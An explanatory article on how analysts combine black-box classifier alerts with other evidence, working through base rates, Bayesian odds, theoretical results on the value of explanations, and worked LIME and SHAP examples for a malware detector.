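# Explaining black-box classifiers to human analysts: the last-mile synthesis problem

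## What does an analyst have to do after a classifier raises an alert?

A classifier is a computer model that assigns a case to a class. For example, it might label a card payment "fraud" or "genuine", a file "malware" or "harmless", or a chest X-ray "collapsed lung" or "clear". Security teams, banks, hospitals and intelligence agencies run classifiers over more material than their staff could read, and people then look at what the model has flagged. Many of the most accurate classifiers are black boxes, meaning that their users cannot follow how they get from input to output. *SoK* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2022), a review of explainable machine learning in computer security, counts neural networks and random forests (which pool the outputs of many decision trees) as black boxes. A single decision tree or a linear regression is not one, because a person can read the model directly.

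The analyst receives the classifier's output, weighs it with any other evidence, and decides or reports. For about a decade, researchers have tried to help analysts by attaching explanations to the output, such as a list of the features that raised the score or a similar past case. Whether these explanations improve analysts' judgements depends a good deal on what the judgement involves.

### One alert

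Suppose a company runs a classifier over events on its employees' laptops. Each time a program starts, the model receives numbers describing which program launched which, how long the command was, how random its characters look, the hour, and the age of any internet domain involved. One afternoon, a word processor on a laptop in the accounts department launches a script that contacts a domain registered three days earlier. The model returns a score of 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. Any score above the company's threshold of 0.90 raises an alert in the analyst's queue.

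The analyst can check things that were never in the model's input, such as whether the laptop's owner had just opened an email attachment, whether the IT department rolled out a new invoicing macro that week, and whether other machines have contacted the same domain. She can also call the owner and ask. She then has to dismiss the alert, act on it by disconnecting the laptop from the network, or escalate it to colleagues with more time and better tools. Disconnecting the laptop stops an attack if there is one, but it also stops the accounts department's work even if the alert was false. Escalating the alert takes those colleagues away from other work.

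### How much the alert is worth

From the alert alone, the analyst should be less confident that the event is malicious than a score of 0.97 suggests. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 such events are malicious, and that the model catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| No alert | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
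| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,094 alerts, 95 (8.7%) are right, and the other 999 are false positives, harmless events that raised an alert. The model is quite good, but most of its alerts are wrong because the base rate, the share of all cases that truly belong to the class sought, is only 1 in 1,000. Harmless events are so common that 1% of them outnumber nearly all the malicious ones.

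The same result comes out of Bayes' theorem in its odds form, which is the more useful form for an analyst because it keeps the base rate and the evidence apart:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the odds that an event is malicious before anyone looks at the evidence, here 100 to 99,900, or 1/999. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event is malicious than if it is harmless. An alert has a probability of 0.95 for a malicious event and 0.01 for a harmless one, so its likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.01 = 95. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the posterior odds, the odds after the evidence, which are 95/999, or about 0.095. Dividing odds by one plus the odds converts them to a probability, and 0.095/1.095 is again 8.7%. The alert is strong evidence, but the probability is still low because so few events are malicious.

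Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through figures like these for a small computer installation. He assumed a million audit records a day and two intrusions a day that touch ten records each, so that 1 record in 50,000 belongs to an attack. If a detector caught every intrusion and flagged only 1 in 100,000 harmless records, about two thirds of its alarms would be real. With a detection rate of 70%, which he thought more realistic, the share falls to 58%. If the false alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, even when the detector catches every intrusion. Axelsson believed that a security officer in that position would soon learn to ignore all alarms, even if there were few enough to investigate every one. He had no measurements to support this, and he acknowledged that the frequencies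 were assumptions too, but the arithmetic holds for any figures of that order. He noted that people tend to leave out the base rate when they solve such problems by intuition, and said that the answer had surprised him as well. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000), the journal version, kept the conclusion that false alarms are the limiting factor for such systems, but allowed that the necessary rate might be out of reach only in some cases.

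Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but misses more attacks. Suppose the company raises it until the model catches 80% of attacks and flags 0.1% of harmless events. There are now 80 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so 44% of alerts are correct, but the model misses 20 attacks instead of 5. Every threshold involves this tradeoff because the detection rate and the false alarm rate rise and fall together, so the company's choice of threshold determines how much sorting it leaves to people.

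The score itself can also mislead. *Explainable AI*, Turek's 2019 briefing from the US defence research agency DARPA, gives an example of what users at the time received from a model for detecting ceasefire violations: "This incident is a violation (p = .93)". This means a 93% chance of a violation only if the score is calibrated, so that 93 of every 100 cases with this score really are violations. Calibration depends on the base rate. If half the incidents in the training data were violations, and the model was well calibrated on that data, a score of 0.93 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 13. If only 1 in 100 incidents in the field is a violation, the posterior probability for an incident with this score is about 12%.

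### The last mile

The analyst's final step is to combine the model's output with all the other evidence into one judgement. This is called last-mile synthesis, after the logistics term for the final stretch from the depot to the customer's door. The classifier has narrowed 100,000 events down to 1,094, and the analyst still has to decide which 95 of those matter.

If an analyst could do this step perfectly, she would use the odds form and multiply the current odds by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence. To get from the alert's 8.7% to 50%, she needs further evidence with a ratio of about 10.5. To get to 90%, she needs a ratio of about 95, which is about the same as the alert's own ratio. Evidence can also lower the probability. If the IT department confirms that it sent out a macro that does exactly this, and such a confirmation is fifty times more likely for a harmless event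 than for a malicious one, the probability drops to about 0.2%.

Multiplying in this way is valid only when the pieces of evidence are independent of each other given whether the hypothesis is true. Suppose the analyst looks up the domain, sees that it is three days old, and knows that malicious events involve such new domains twenty times as often as harmless ones. Multiplying gives odds of 20 × 95/999, or about 1.9, and a probability of 66%. But the age of the domain was already in the model's input. If the model made full use of it, she has learned nothing new from the lookup and the probability is still 8.7%. With a black box, she cannot easily tell how much the score already reflects the domain's age, which is one fairly concrete reason to want an explanation. Nobody expects analysts to do this multiplication at their desks, and most of the ratios would be guesses if they did, but it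 is still a useful standard for assessing their judgements.

To decide what to do, the analyst also has to consider the costs of acting and not acting, as well as the probability of an attack. Apart from escalating, the analyst can either disconnect the laptop or leave it alone. Disconnecting it is worthwhile when the probability of an attack times the loss prevented exceeds the probability of a false alarm times the cost of the interruption. At 8.7%, this holds if an attack left alone would cost more than about 10.5 times as much as a needless interruption. Disconnecting may therefore be sensible for a company with payroll data on that laptop. A good final decision can look like distrust of the model or excessive caution, depending on the stakes, so an observer cannot judge it by whether the analyst agreed with the score.

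### From the "semantic gap" to DARPA's programme

Security researchers had identified the need to interpret alerts before explanation became a field of its own. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why machine learning, which did well in other areas, was so little used in working intrusion detection. One reason they gave was a "semantic gap" between a detector's output and a report that a network operator can act on. Many of the systems they had in mind detect anomalies, or departures from normal activity, but an operator needs to know whether an anomaly is an attack. A new invoicing macro, for example, is anomalous on its first day even if harmless. Sommer and Paxson also noted that sites have different policies, so a detector without knowledge of the local policy can't report whether an activity violates it. They objected that researchers tended to stop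 once a system could reliably find deviations, leaving others to interpret them.

DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, took up a broader version of the problem in its explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) programme, which did more than anything else to make explanation a funded research field. The agency formulated the programme in 2015, research began in 2017 and the programme ended in 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). The 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, was aimed at end users who depend on a system's decisions or recommendations. Its first example was an intelligence analyst who needs to know why an algorithm has recommended some activity for investigation.

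DARPA's 2016 call describes the analyst's work in terms that come close to defining last-mile synthesis. Analysts receive recommendations from algorithms and must decide which items to pursue with more resources and which to report as supporting evidence. They have to prune false alarms and notice when a model has drifted and no longer fits the data it receives. They also spend time working out whether a recommended item supports or contradicts the hypotheses they are already considering. The passage ends, "Effective explanations would greatly help with all of these tasks". That was a reasonable hope, but DARPA offered no evidence for it there, and in its evaluation plan it allowed that explanations might contribute to a user's performance "positively or negatively".

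Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, described an explanation as an interface between people and a decision maker that is both an accurate proxy of the decision maker and comprehensible to people. An explanation that is easy to follow may still be wrong about the model, and an accurate one may be useless to an analyst with forty alerts left in the queue. They listed the user's available time among the factors that should shape an explanation, but found no work in their survey that had measured how long people need to understand one. They also separated global interpretability, where a person can follow the whole logic of a model, from local interpretability, which covers only the reasons for a specific decision. The analyst with the laptop alert mostly needs the local kind, although knowing where the model tends to fail would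 also help her.

Developers can make a classifier's output understandable in two broad ways. They can build a model that people can read, or they can keep the black box and use a separate method to explain its output afterwards, which is called a post hoc explanation. DARPA funded both approaches, along with attempts to make neural networks learn features that are easier to explain. In the post hoc approach, which the agency called model induction, the method feeds varied inputs to the black box, observes the outputs, and infers a simpler model of its behaviour. This works on almost any model, so it suits organisations that have already bought a classifier, but the simpler model only approximates the original.

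The programme's tests measured several possible effects of an explanation separately. Gunning and Aha's 2019 progress report, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, listed user satisfaction, the user's mental model (how well a person understands the system and can predict what it will do), task performance (including whether the explanation improves the user's decision) and appropriate trust. The experiments compared people who used the same system with explanations, without them, and with partial ones, and added a conventional system that could not explain itself as a baseline. The comparison between using the system with and without explanations is the important one, because a better underlying model cannot account for the difference.

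Early results were mixed. Turek reported in 2019 that users preferred explanations, that explanations produced appropriate trust, and that they "sometimes" improved people's predictions of what the model would do; incorrect explanations made all three worse. Turek's July 2021 slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, summarize user studies with 12,700 participants, 10,800 of whom took part unsupervised, for instance on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform. Users still preferred systems that gave explanations, but explanations improved task performance only when the task was hard enough, and the effort of interpreting them could hinder people. The slides give no effect sizes, and most participants were not analysts, so these findings are a poor basis for predicting what would happen in a security team.

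Much of the security research that followed skipped the test. Nadeem and colleagues reviewed more than 300 papers and classified 75 studies in detail. They found that 58% of the works aimed to support the people who use a model's output, but that only 14% of the cases included user studies. Many of the applications were designed with little understanding of how an analyst would fit them into her work. Interviews with practitioners have since explained some of this, and there are now many laboratory experiments, but the publication of a method is not evidence that anyone has tested it with an analyst.

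Whether an explanation appears to help an analyst depends heavily on what is measured. It might make her more confident, but that is useful only if her confidence rises more for the 95 real attacks than for the 999 false alarms. It might make her faster, which matters with 1,094 alerts waiting, but an analyst who dismissed every alert unread would be very fast and right 91% of the time, and would miss every attack the model had caught. An explanation might also make her decision easier to defend. This is a practical need, because Nadeem and colleagues noted that courts do not admit a model's output as evidence unless a forensic analyst can justify how it bears on the case. However, an explanation can meet this need whether or not the decision was correct.

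The case for explanations in last-mile synthesis depends on accuracy, which is different from all of these. Suppose one analyst gets the score and the rest of the evidence, and another gets the same things plus an explanation. The explanation improves accuracy if the second analyst catches more of the real attacks or wrongly acts on fewer harmless events, without doing worse on the other measure.

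## When can an explanation add anything to the model's answer?

An explanation can make an analyst more accurate only if it changes her conclusion about some cases, so it has to give her something that the score alone did not. Two theoretical results on whether it can do this seem to contradict each other because they make different assumptions about what the person can see. One is that a person decides better with an interpretable model than with a black box, and the other is that an explanation cannot help anyone who reasons perfectly from the information she already has. Comparing their assumptions shows fairly precisely when an explanation could help.

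### Two sensors in series

*Why Interpretability in Machine Learning?* (Varshney, Khanduri and colleagues, 2018) responds to the claim that only a model's accuracy matters. It argues that the combined accuracy of the model and the person is what counts in high-stakes work, because the person makes the final decision. To analyse the pair, the paper borrows a set-up from the theory of sensor networks. Two sensors observe the same event. One condenses its observation into a short message and sends it to the other, which combines the message with its own observation and decides. The sender stands for the classifier and the receiver for the analyst.

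Call the truth Y (1 for malicious, 0 for harmless), the classifier's observation X₁ and the analyst's own observation X₂. The classifier computes the likelihood ratio of what it has observed:

Λ(X₁) = P(X₁ | Y = 1) / P(X₁ | Y = 0)

It then quantises this ratio, sorting it into one of k bands, and sends the analyst only the band. With k = 2, she gets a verdict of "alert" or "no alert", which is how Varshney and colleagues represent a black box. They represent an interpretable model as a graded message with more than two bands, because a decision tree, a set of rules or a post hoc explanation also divides the cases into finer groups.

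Suppose the earlier laptop classifier grades its 1,094 alerts as "high" or "moderate". The last column of the table shows the probability of an attack after the analyst finds evidence that is independent of the model's inputs and has a likelihood ratio of 10.

| Message | Malicious | Harmless | Probability of attack | After the analyst's own evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any alert | 95 | 999 | 8.7% | 49% |
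| High | 60 | 60 | 50% | 91% |
| Moderate | 35 | 939 | 3.6% | 27% |

With the bare alert, the same evidence always leaves her estimate of the probability of an attack near 49%, whereas the graded alert leaves her either fairly sure of an attack or inclined to doubt it.

Varshney and colleagues compared messages by their Chernoff information, a measure of how easily one can tell two probability distributions apart. The two distributions here are those of the messages for malicious events and for harmless ones. If message j has probability pⱼ for a malicious event and qⱼ for a harmless one, then

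C = −log min Σⱼ pⱼ^(1−λ) qⱼ^λ

where λ lies between 0 and 1 and takes whatever value makes the sum smallest. If malicious and harmless events produce the same messages equally often, the sum is 1 and C is 0. The further apart the distributions are, the smaller the sum and the larger C. A classical theorem of Chernoff's connects this to mistakes: after n independent observations, the lowest achievable probability of error shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−nC).

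For the bare verdict in the laptop example, the smallest sum is about 0.314 and C is 1.16. Splitting the alerts into high and moderate lowers the sum to 0.285 and raises C to 1.26. Splitting a band lowers the sum at every λ if the two halves have different likelihood ratios. Here the undivided alert had a ratio of 95, while high alerts have 999 and moderate ones 37. If the company split its alerts by whether the laptop's serial number was odd or even, both halves would keep a ratio of 95 and the finer message would add nothing to the verdict.

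The analyst's own evidence does not change the comparison. It is independent of the model's observation once the truth is fixed, so it multiplies the sum by the same factor however finely the model grades. (The published proof adds the two Chernoff informations, which is exact only when the same λ minimises both, but the conclusion still holds because the inequality is true at every λ.) Varshney and colleagues concluded that a model with more than two output levels leads to fewer errors than one with two. They did not have to assume that the analyst is a good observer, so her evidence can be very noisy, and may even be a hunch that nobody could write down as data.

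### A finer score is not yet an explanation

This conclusion is limited because Chernoff's theorem describes how quickly errors shrink over many observations, whereas an analyst usually decides on a single alert. The grade cannot make an ideal analyst's decisions worse, since she can ignore it, but it helps only if it changes what she does. Suppose she has no other evidence and wants to make as few wrong decisions as possible. Without the grade, she leaves all 1,094 laptops connected and makes 95 errors. If she instead disconnects the 120 laptops with high alerts, 60 of those decisions are wrong, and she wrongly leaves 35 other laptops connected, for the same total of 95 errors.

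The grade becomes useful when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. If a missed attack does five times as much harm as a needless interruption, she still should not disconnect anything on the bare alert, and the missed attacks do as much harm as 475 interruptions. With the grade, she disconnects the 120, and the total harm falls to the equivalent of 235 interruptions. But if an attack does more than about 27 times as much harm as an interruption, she should disconnect on moderate alerts too, and the grade is again of no use.

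A more serious difficulty with using the theorem to defend explanations, which Varshney and colleagues pointed out themselves, is that their abstraction does not distinguish a model people can really understand from a black box that reports its score in bands. The laptop classifier already returns a score of 0.97, but an analyst can't tell from that number how the model arrived at it. Varshney and colleagues also warned that more bands do not mean more interpretability, because people can process only so much. They cited an estimate that computers communicate at billions of bits per second and people at hundreds.

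In fact, the assumptions leave no room for anything beyond the score. If the analyst's evidence is independent of the model's, and she combines the two perfectly, then

posterior odds = prior odds × Λ(X₁) × likelihood ratio of X₂

The model's observation affects the conclusion only through its likelihood ratio. Two events with the same ratio call for the same conclusion, whichever features produced it, so an explanation adds nothing to a well calibrated score. The theorem is a good argument for showing analysts the score instead of a bare alert. An explanation can add something only if at least one of the theorem's assumptions fails.

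Varshney and colleagues acknowledged that the human's evidence and the machine's may be strongly correlated. They conjectured that their main conclusion would still hold in that case, but did not prove it. They also worked with known probability distributions, as if the training data were unlimited. In that setting black boxes and interpretable models are equally accurate, but this may not be true of models trained on finite data.

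### An ideal analyst has no use for explanations

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) ask what an explanation is worth to the best possible user. They imagine an agent who knows exactly how often each combination of signals occurs with each state of the world. She updates her beliefs by Bayes' theorem and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. Her expected payoff from a given set of information, R, is the most a real person with the same information could expect.

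Let X be the features of the case, Ŷ the model's prediction and Z the explanation. A post hoc method computes Z from the features and the prediction. Proposition 1 is then

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

An agent who already has the features and the prediction gains nothing from the explanation.

The proof relies on a theorem about garbling that the statistician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s. One signal is a garbling of another if someone could produce it from the other without looking at the truth, by calculating, discarding parts or adding noise. "Alert" is a garbling of the score 0.97, because anyone who knows the score and the threshold can work out that there was an alert. Blackwell proved that a garbled signal is never worth more than the original, whatever the decision or payoffs.

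What the agent knows is worth the same with or without the explanation, because each set of information is a garbling of the other. An agent who has the features and the prediction can run the explanation method to get the explanation, and an agent who has all three can discard it. This holds even if the method draws random samples, because adding noise unrelated to the truth is also garbling.

The proposition still holds if the analyst has evidence that the model lacks. If she has phoned the laptop's owner, the features X include what the owner told her. An explanation computed from the model's inputs cannot contain anything about that call, although the explanation might affect how much weight she gives to what the owner said.

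Guo, Ustun and Hullman add the corollary that an ideal agent who sees everything that went into the model doesn't need the prediction either, so R(X, Ŷ) = R(X). Classifiers are still useful because real analysts, unlike the ideal agent, cannot work out the probability of an attack in their heads from the raw record of an event. Guo, Ustun and Hullman conclude that anyone who offers an explanation is assuming that its user falls short of the ideal. They also define three measures of an explanation's value and use them to reanalyse earlier experiments. Designers should therefore begin the case for an explanation with the particular shortfall it is meant to repair.

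The two results are compatible because the person sees all of X₁ in Proposition 1 and never sees it in the sensor set-up. In Proposition 1 she also knows what X₁ implies, so she can learn nothing new from a message about it. In the sensor set-up she learns more from a finer message. As the number of bands grows, that message approaches the full likelihood ratio, and an ideal receiver would gain nothing from further detail about X₁.

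### What the analyst cannot see or work out

In the simplest case, an explanation adds something because the analyst does not see the model's inputs. If her console shows only "0.97", an explanation that mentions a domain registered three days ago gives her a fact she can check or compare with what she knows about the accounts department. However, a list of the inputs would give her the same fact, without any claim about how the model used it. An experiment that compares an explanation with a bare score may therefore measure the benefit of showing people the data. To find out whether the explanation itself helps, experimenters have to show the comparison group the inputs too.

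Listing the inputs is not enough if there are thousands of them, or if the analyst cannot work out what they imply. Processing a signal cannot increase the information it holds about something else. This result from information theory, called the data processing inequality, is much like the garbling argument. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to information theory, adds that processing can still make a computation tractable and reduce the impact of noise. For example, a malicious command often arrives encoded as what look like random characters. The encoded and decoded text contain exactly the same information, but most analysts can read only the decoded text.

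*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this intuition with a measure of information that accounts for what the observer can model and compute. By this measure, computation can create information, which violates the data processing inequality. This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem, which concerns a user with unlimited ability. Decoding a command is valuable only to an observer who cannot decode it in her head, and an explanation can likewise be valuable to an analyst who could not work out its content herself.

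Guo, Ustun and Hullman sketched how an explanation could help imperfect users. One kind of user takes in the features imprecisely, like an analyst who skims a long event record. An explanation helps her if she can infer the correct answer more easily from it than from the features. Another user has accurate beliefs but chooses erratically, perhaps because she is short of time. She may be able to judge whether the prediction is right by checking whether the highlighted features are the ones she would expect to matter. A user who doesn't know how features or predictions relate to the correct answer could benefit only if the explanation explicitly included how likely the prediction was to be right. On this account, a trainee could gain less from the same explanation than an experienced colleague, despite having more to learn.

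### Counting the same evidence twice

An analyst who sees and understands the inputs can still count evidence twice, as with the domain's age earlier, if she does not know what the model has used. The odds form needs one change to cover this case:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the alert × likelihood ratio of the evidence, given the alert

The last factor is how many times more often the evidence appears among the 95 real attacks than among the 999 false alarms. If the analyst finds something that is ten times as common in malicious events as in harmless ones generally, the ratio among these alerts can be quite different from ten.

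| Relation of the evidence to the alert | Likelihood ratio, given the alert | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of everything the model used | 10 | 49% |
| Partly counted by the model | 3 (for example) | 22% |
| Fully counted by the model | 1 | 8.7% |

In the bottom row, the evidence appears equally often in true and false alerts, so an analyst who still multiplies the odds by 10 counts the evidence twice. Suppose again that an attack costs five times as much as a needless interruption, and that all 1,094 alerts come with evidence of this kind. She would believe each alert had a 49% chance of being a real attack and disconnect every laptop. This would prevent 95 attacks, which together cost as much as 475 needless interruptions, but it would cause 999 needless interruptions.

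*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example with similar numbers. A disease affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and a model each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. A flag from either one means a 6.5% chance of disease, and flags from both mean 83.1% if they rest on separate evidence. If the doctor and the model are responding to the same shadow on the same X-ray, the second flag adds little and the chance stays near 6.5%. The doctor therefore can't tell from the agreement alone whether it justifies treatment or is barely better than a single flag.

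Calibration does not solve this problem. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) studies fixed rules for turning calibrated probabilities from two or more parties into a yes-or-no answer. It proves that any rule that does not essentially always defer to the same party will, in some situations, be less accurate than the least accurate party. Averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote and following whoever is most confident all fail in this way. The only exception is that a rule can defer to a party who is completely certain, because a calibrated probability of 0 or 1 is never wrong.

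The laptop example shows why such a rule cannot exist. The probability of an attack is 8.7% from the alert alone and about 1% from the analyst's evidence alone. Both figures can be perfectly calibrated, yet the correct combination is 49% in one company and 8.7% in another, depending on what information the model has used. Peng and colleagues found that predictions can be combined successfully in other settings if they are independent, or if it is known how the predictions and outcomes vary together, which usually has to be learned from data. An analyst with only a black-box model and its score generally has neither independent predictions nor this knowledge.

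The theoretical case for an explanation is strongest when the analyst can't tell whether the model has already used a piece of evidence. Suppose two alerts look the same in the queue, but the model had the domain's age for only the first because the lookup service failed for the second. The analyst then looks up both domains and finds that both are three days old. The model has already taken this into account for the first alert, so it is new evidence only for the second. Even a perfectly calibrated score can't show this difference, but an explanation that correctly lists what raised the score can. The score was sufficient in the sensor theorem because the theorem's independence assumption excluded this situation.

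Even then the explanation gives only rough guidance. If it attributes 40% of the score to the domain's age, she knows to discount that finding heavily, but she does not know what likelihood ratio to use, because a share of a score is a different quantity. A published list of the model's inputs would give her some of the same guidance more easily. She could see from it that the phone call to the owner is certainly new evidence, but not whether the model had used the domain's age in this case.

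Amin and colleagues also worked out when double counting makes a person worse off than she would be without the model. They split the effect of assistance into the value of the model's information to someone who uses it perfectly, minus a penalty for using it badly. In their mathematical model, a person and a machine estimate an unknown quantity from a common pool of cues. The person knows how reliable she and the machine are, but treats their estimates as independent. If she already has less than half of the machine's cues, its estimate always helps her. If she has more than half, a weak machine harms her, and the machine helps only once it is capable enough.

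Suppose the person's cues are as informative as her prior knowledge, the machine's cues are half as informative, and she already has two thirds of them. Their formulas give her an average squared error of 0.500 when she works alone. With the machine's estimate, the error would fall to 0.483 if she reasoned perfectly but rise to 0.507 if she treated the estimate as independent of what she knows. An informative estimate can therefore make her less accurate. The 0.507 figure assumes that she ignores the overlap altogether. Experiments suggest that people tend to make this mistake, but they don't show how close analysts come to ignoring overlap completely. Amin and colleagues suggest better interfaces as one remedy, including ones that separate what is new in the machine's output from what the person already knows.

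### Complementary information

All of these cases depend on who knows what. Complementary information is information about the true answer that one party has and the other lacks or has not used. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, proposed a way to measure it. Let D be the decisions that a person has made and V some further signal, such as the model's predictions. The complementary value of V is

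R(D, V) − R(D)

where R is again the payoff of an ideal agent with that information. The idea is that any information a person has used will show up in how her decisions vary. If an ideal agent who knows her decisions could still do much better with V, then V contains something that she has not exploited. If the difference is small, either V has little to do with the truth or she has already made use of it.

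The measure can identify information that either a model or a person has and the other lacks. Guo, Wu and colleagues used it to compare radiologists' written chest X-ray reports with five image models, taking blood tests for heart problems as the true answer. Every model contained information that the reports lacked, and vice versa. In a second analysis, of people judging whether videos were deepfakes, the model's predictions captured about 65% of the available information and people's own judgements about 15%. People who saw the model's predictions reached only about 30%, so they did not use most of the information the predictions could have added.

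A model's accuracy is a poor guide to its complementary value, because a classifier that gets better at spotting what analysts would have noticed anyway scores higher on tests without helping them much. Guo, Wu and colleagues tested this with 421 people recruited online, who guessed house prices first alone and then with a model's prediction. The researchers disguised two of the six features so that people could not interpret them. One model used all six features, with some noise added, and the other used only the four that people could read. The two were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. The six-feature model reduced people's errors by 6.24 percentage points and the four-feature model by 5.96, a small difference in the expected direction.

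The type of explanation made a larger difference. With the six-feature model, participants who saw no explanation improved by 5.96 points. Those who saw a standard feature attribution, a table showing how many dollars each feature added to or subtracted from the predicted price, improved by 5.88. Those who saw the same table with highlights on the features that gave the model information missing from people's unaided guesses improved by 6.94. With the four-feature model, which had less to add, participants who saw the highlighted table improved by only 5.31 points, below that model's average.

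The researchers describe the experiment as a proof of concept because they built the complementary information into the task by disguising two features. To choose the highlights, they also needed earlier human guesses and the true prices. A security team doing the same would need records of what its analysts concluded without the model and of which alerts turned out to be real attacks.

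## What forms do explanations take, and what does each one say?

An analyst's console might show a score alongside a list of features, a highlighted stretch of code, a rule, a similar past case, a change that would cancel the alert, or a measure of how sure the model is. Most post hoc methods produce feature attributions, which indicate how much each input feature contributed to the score. *Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics* (Bhusal, Shin and colleagues, 2023) classifies 17 post hoc methods, of which 15 produce feature attributions, one produces rules and one produces counterfactuals (changes to the input that would alter the verdict).

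A small example shows how differently these forms can describe the same score. Suppose a malware classifier uses only two features of a Windows program. Feature A is packing, which means that the program's author has compressed or encrypted the code so that nobody can read it until it runs. Feature B is a request for the Windows functions that write into another program's memory. Many commercial installers are packed, and debugging tools write into other programs' memory, but a program with both features may be smuggling hidden code into a running process. The classifier gives these scores:

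| | Does not write to other programs' memory | Writes to other programs' memory (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Not packed | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Packed (A) | 0.3 | 0.9 |

If the alert threshold is 0.5, neither feature raises an alert alone, and the two together do.

### LIME: a straight line through nearby cases

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It works on any classifier because it needs only the scores. The idea is that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave almost linearly close to one particular case. To explain one score, LIME goes through four steps:

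1. It rewrites the case as a list of simple components, each present or absent. For an email these could be its words, and for a program the Windows functions it requests.
2. It creates variants of the case by removing components at random, and runs the classifier on each variant.
3. It weights each variant z by its similarity to the original case x. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the two and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
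4. It picks a limited number of components and fits a linear formula to the scores, choosing the coefficients that minimise Σ weight(z) × (classifier's score for z − formula's score for z)².

The explanation consists of the coefficients, which an analyst usually sees as a short bar chart, with components that raised the score in one colour and those that lowered it in another.

The packed program has only four variants, so no sampling is necessary. If all four have equal weight, the best-fitting formula is −0.025 + 0.45 × A + 0.35 × B. It gives the program itself a score of 0.775, although the classifier gave it 0.9. If each removed component instead halves a variant's weight, the coefficients become 0.53 and 0.43 and the formula's score rises to 0.84. The explanation therefore depends partly on how fast the weights fall as components are removed, a setting most analysts would never see.

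Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a linear formula may fail where the model is strongly non-linear even close to the case, and suggested showing users an estimate of how well the formula fits. That estimate would help here, because the gap between 0.775 and 0.9 suggests that the two features interact. Without the estimate, the analyst sees only two bars and may assume that each feature is moderately suspicious.

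LIME can still expose a badly trained model. In Ribeiro and colleagues' example, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on test data, but the explanations listed words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". The word "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Anyone who sees this list can tell that the model would fail on posts from elsewhere. LIME was also fast enough for practical use in 2016. It explained a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 variants, although an image classifier took about ten minutes per picture.

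### SHAP: dividing the credit

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, pointed out that LIME and five other methods all express the score as a constant plus one contribution per feature. They showed that only one way of dividing the credit satisfies three conditions: the contributions must add up to the score, a missing feature must receive nothing, and a feature's contribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature matters at least as much in every combination of features. Lloyd Shapley proposed this division in game theory in 1953, as a way to share a payout among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee called their version SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations.

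Let v(S) be the model's score when only the features in the set S are known, and M the number of features. The contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The last bracket is the rise in the score when i joins the features in S. The factorials make the result an average over every order in which the features could arrive.

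The packed program's two features can arrive in two orders. If packing comes first, it raises the score from 0.1 to 0.3, and the memory writes then raise it to 0.9. If the memory writes come first, they raise the score to 0.2, and packing then raises it to 0.9. The averages are

φ(A) = ½ (0.3 − 0.1) + ½ (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.45
φ(B) = ½ (0.2 − 0.1) + ½ (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.35

The two Shapley contributions, 0.45 for packing and 0.35 for memory writes, account for the whole rise of 0.8 above the starting score of 0.1, but they don't show that only the combination is alarming. Alone, packing adds 0.2 and memory writes add 0.1. The remaining 0.5 appears only when both are present, and the Shapley formula gives half of it to each. A different classifier that scored packing alone at 0.55, memory writes alone at 0.45 and both together at 0.9 would produce the same two contributions.

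The analyst needs to know which of these classifiers she has. Suppose she confirms that the program's publisher packs all its products to deter copying, so she no longer counts packing as suspicious. Subtracting packing's contribution from 0.9 leaves 0.45, close to the alert threshold. But the classifier's score for an unpacked program that writes to other programs' memory is 0.2.

Real malware data contain such combinations. In *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) measured how much information pairs of feature groups provide jointly beyond what each provides alone. In EMBER-2024, a public collection of features from Windows programs, the largest values, about 0.20 bits, occurred among the groups that describe a file's layout, header, digital signature and imported functions. SHAP can be extended to report such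 effects. *Tree SHAP*, the version for models made of decision trees, estimates an interaction index, according to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022). For the packed program, such an explanation would list 0.2 for packing, 0.1 for memory writes and 0.5 for the pair. But a classifier with 135 features has 9,045 pairs, so a display can show only a few.

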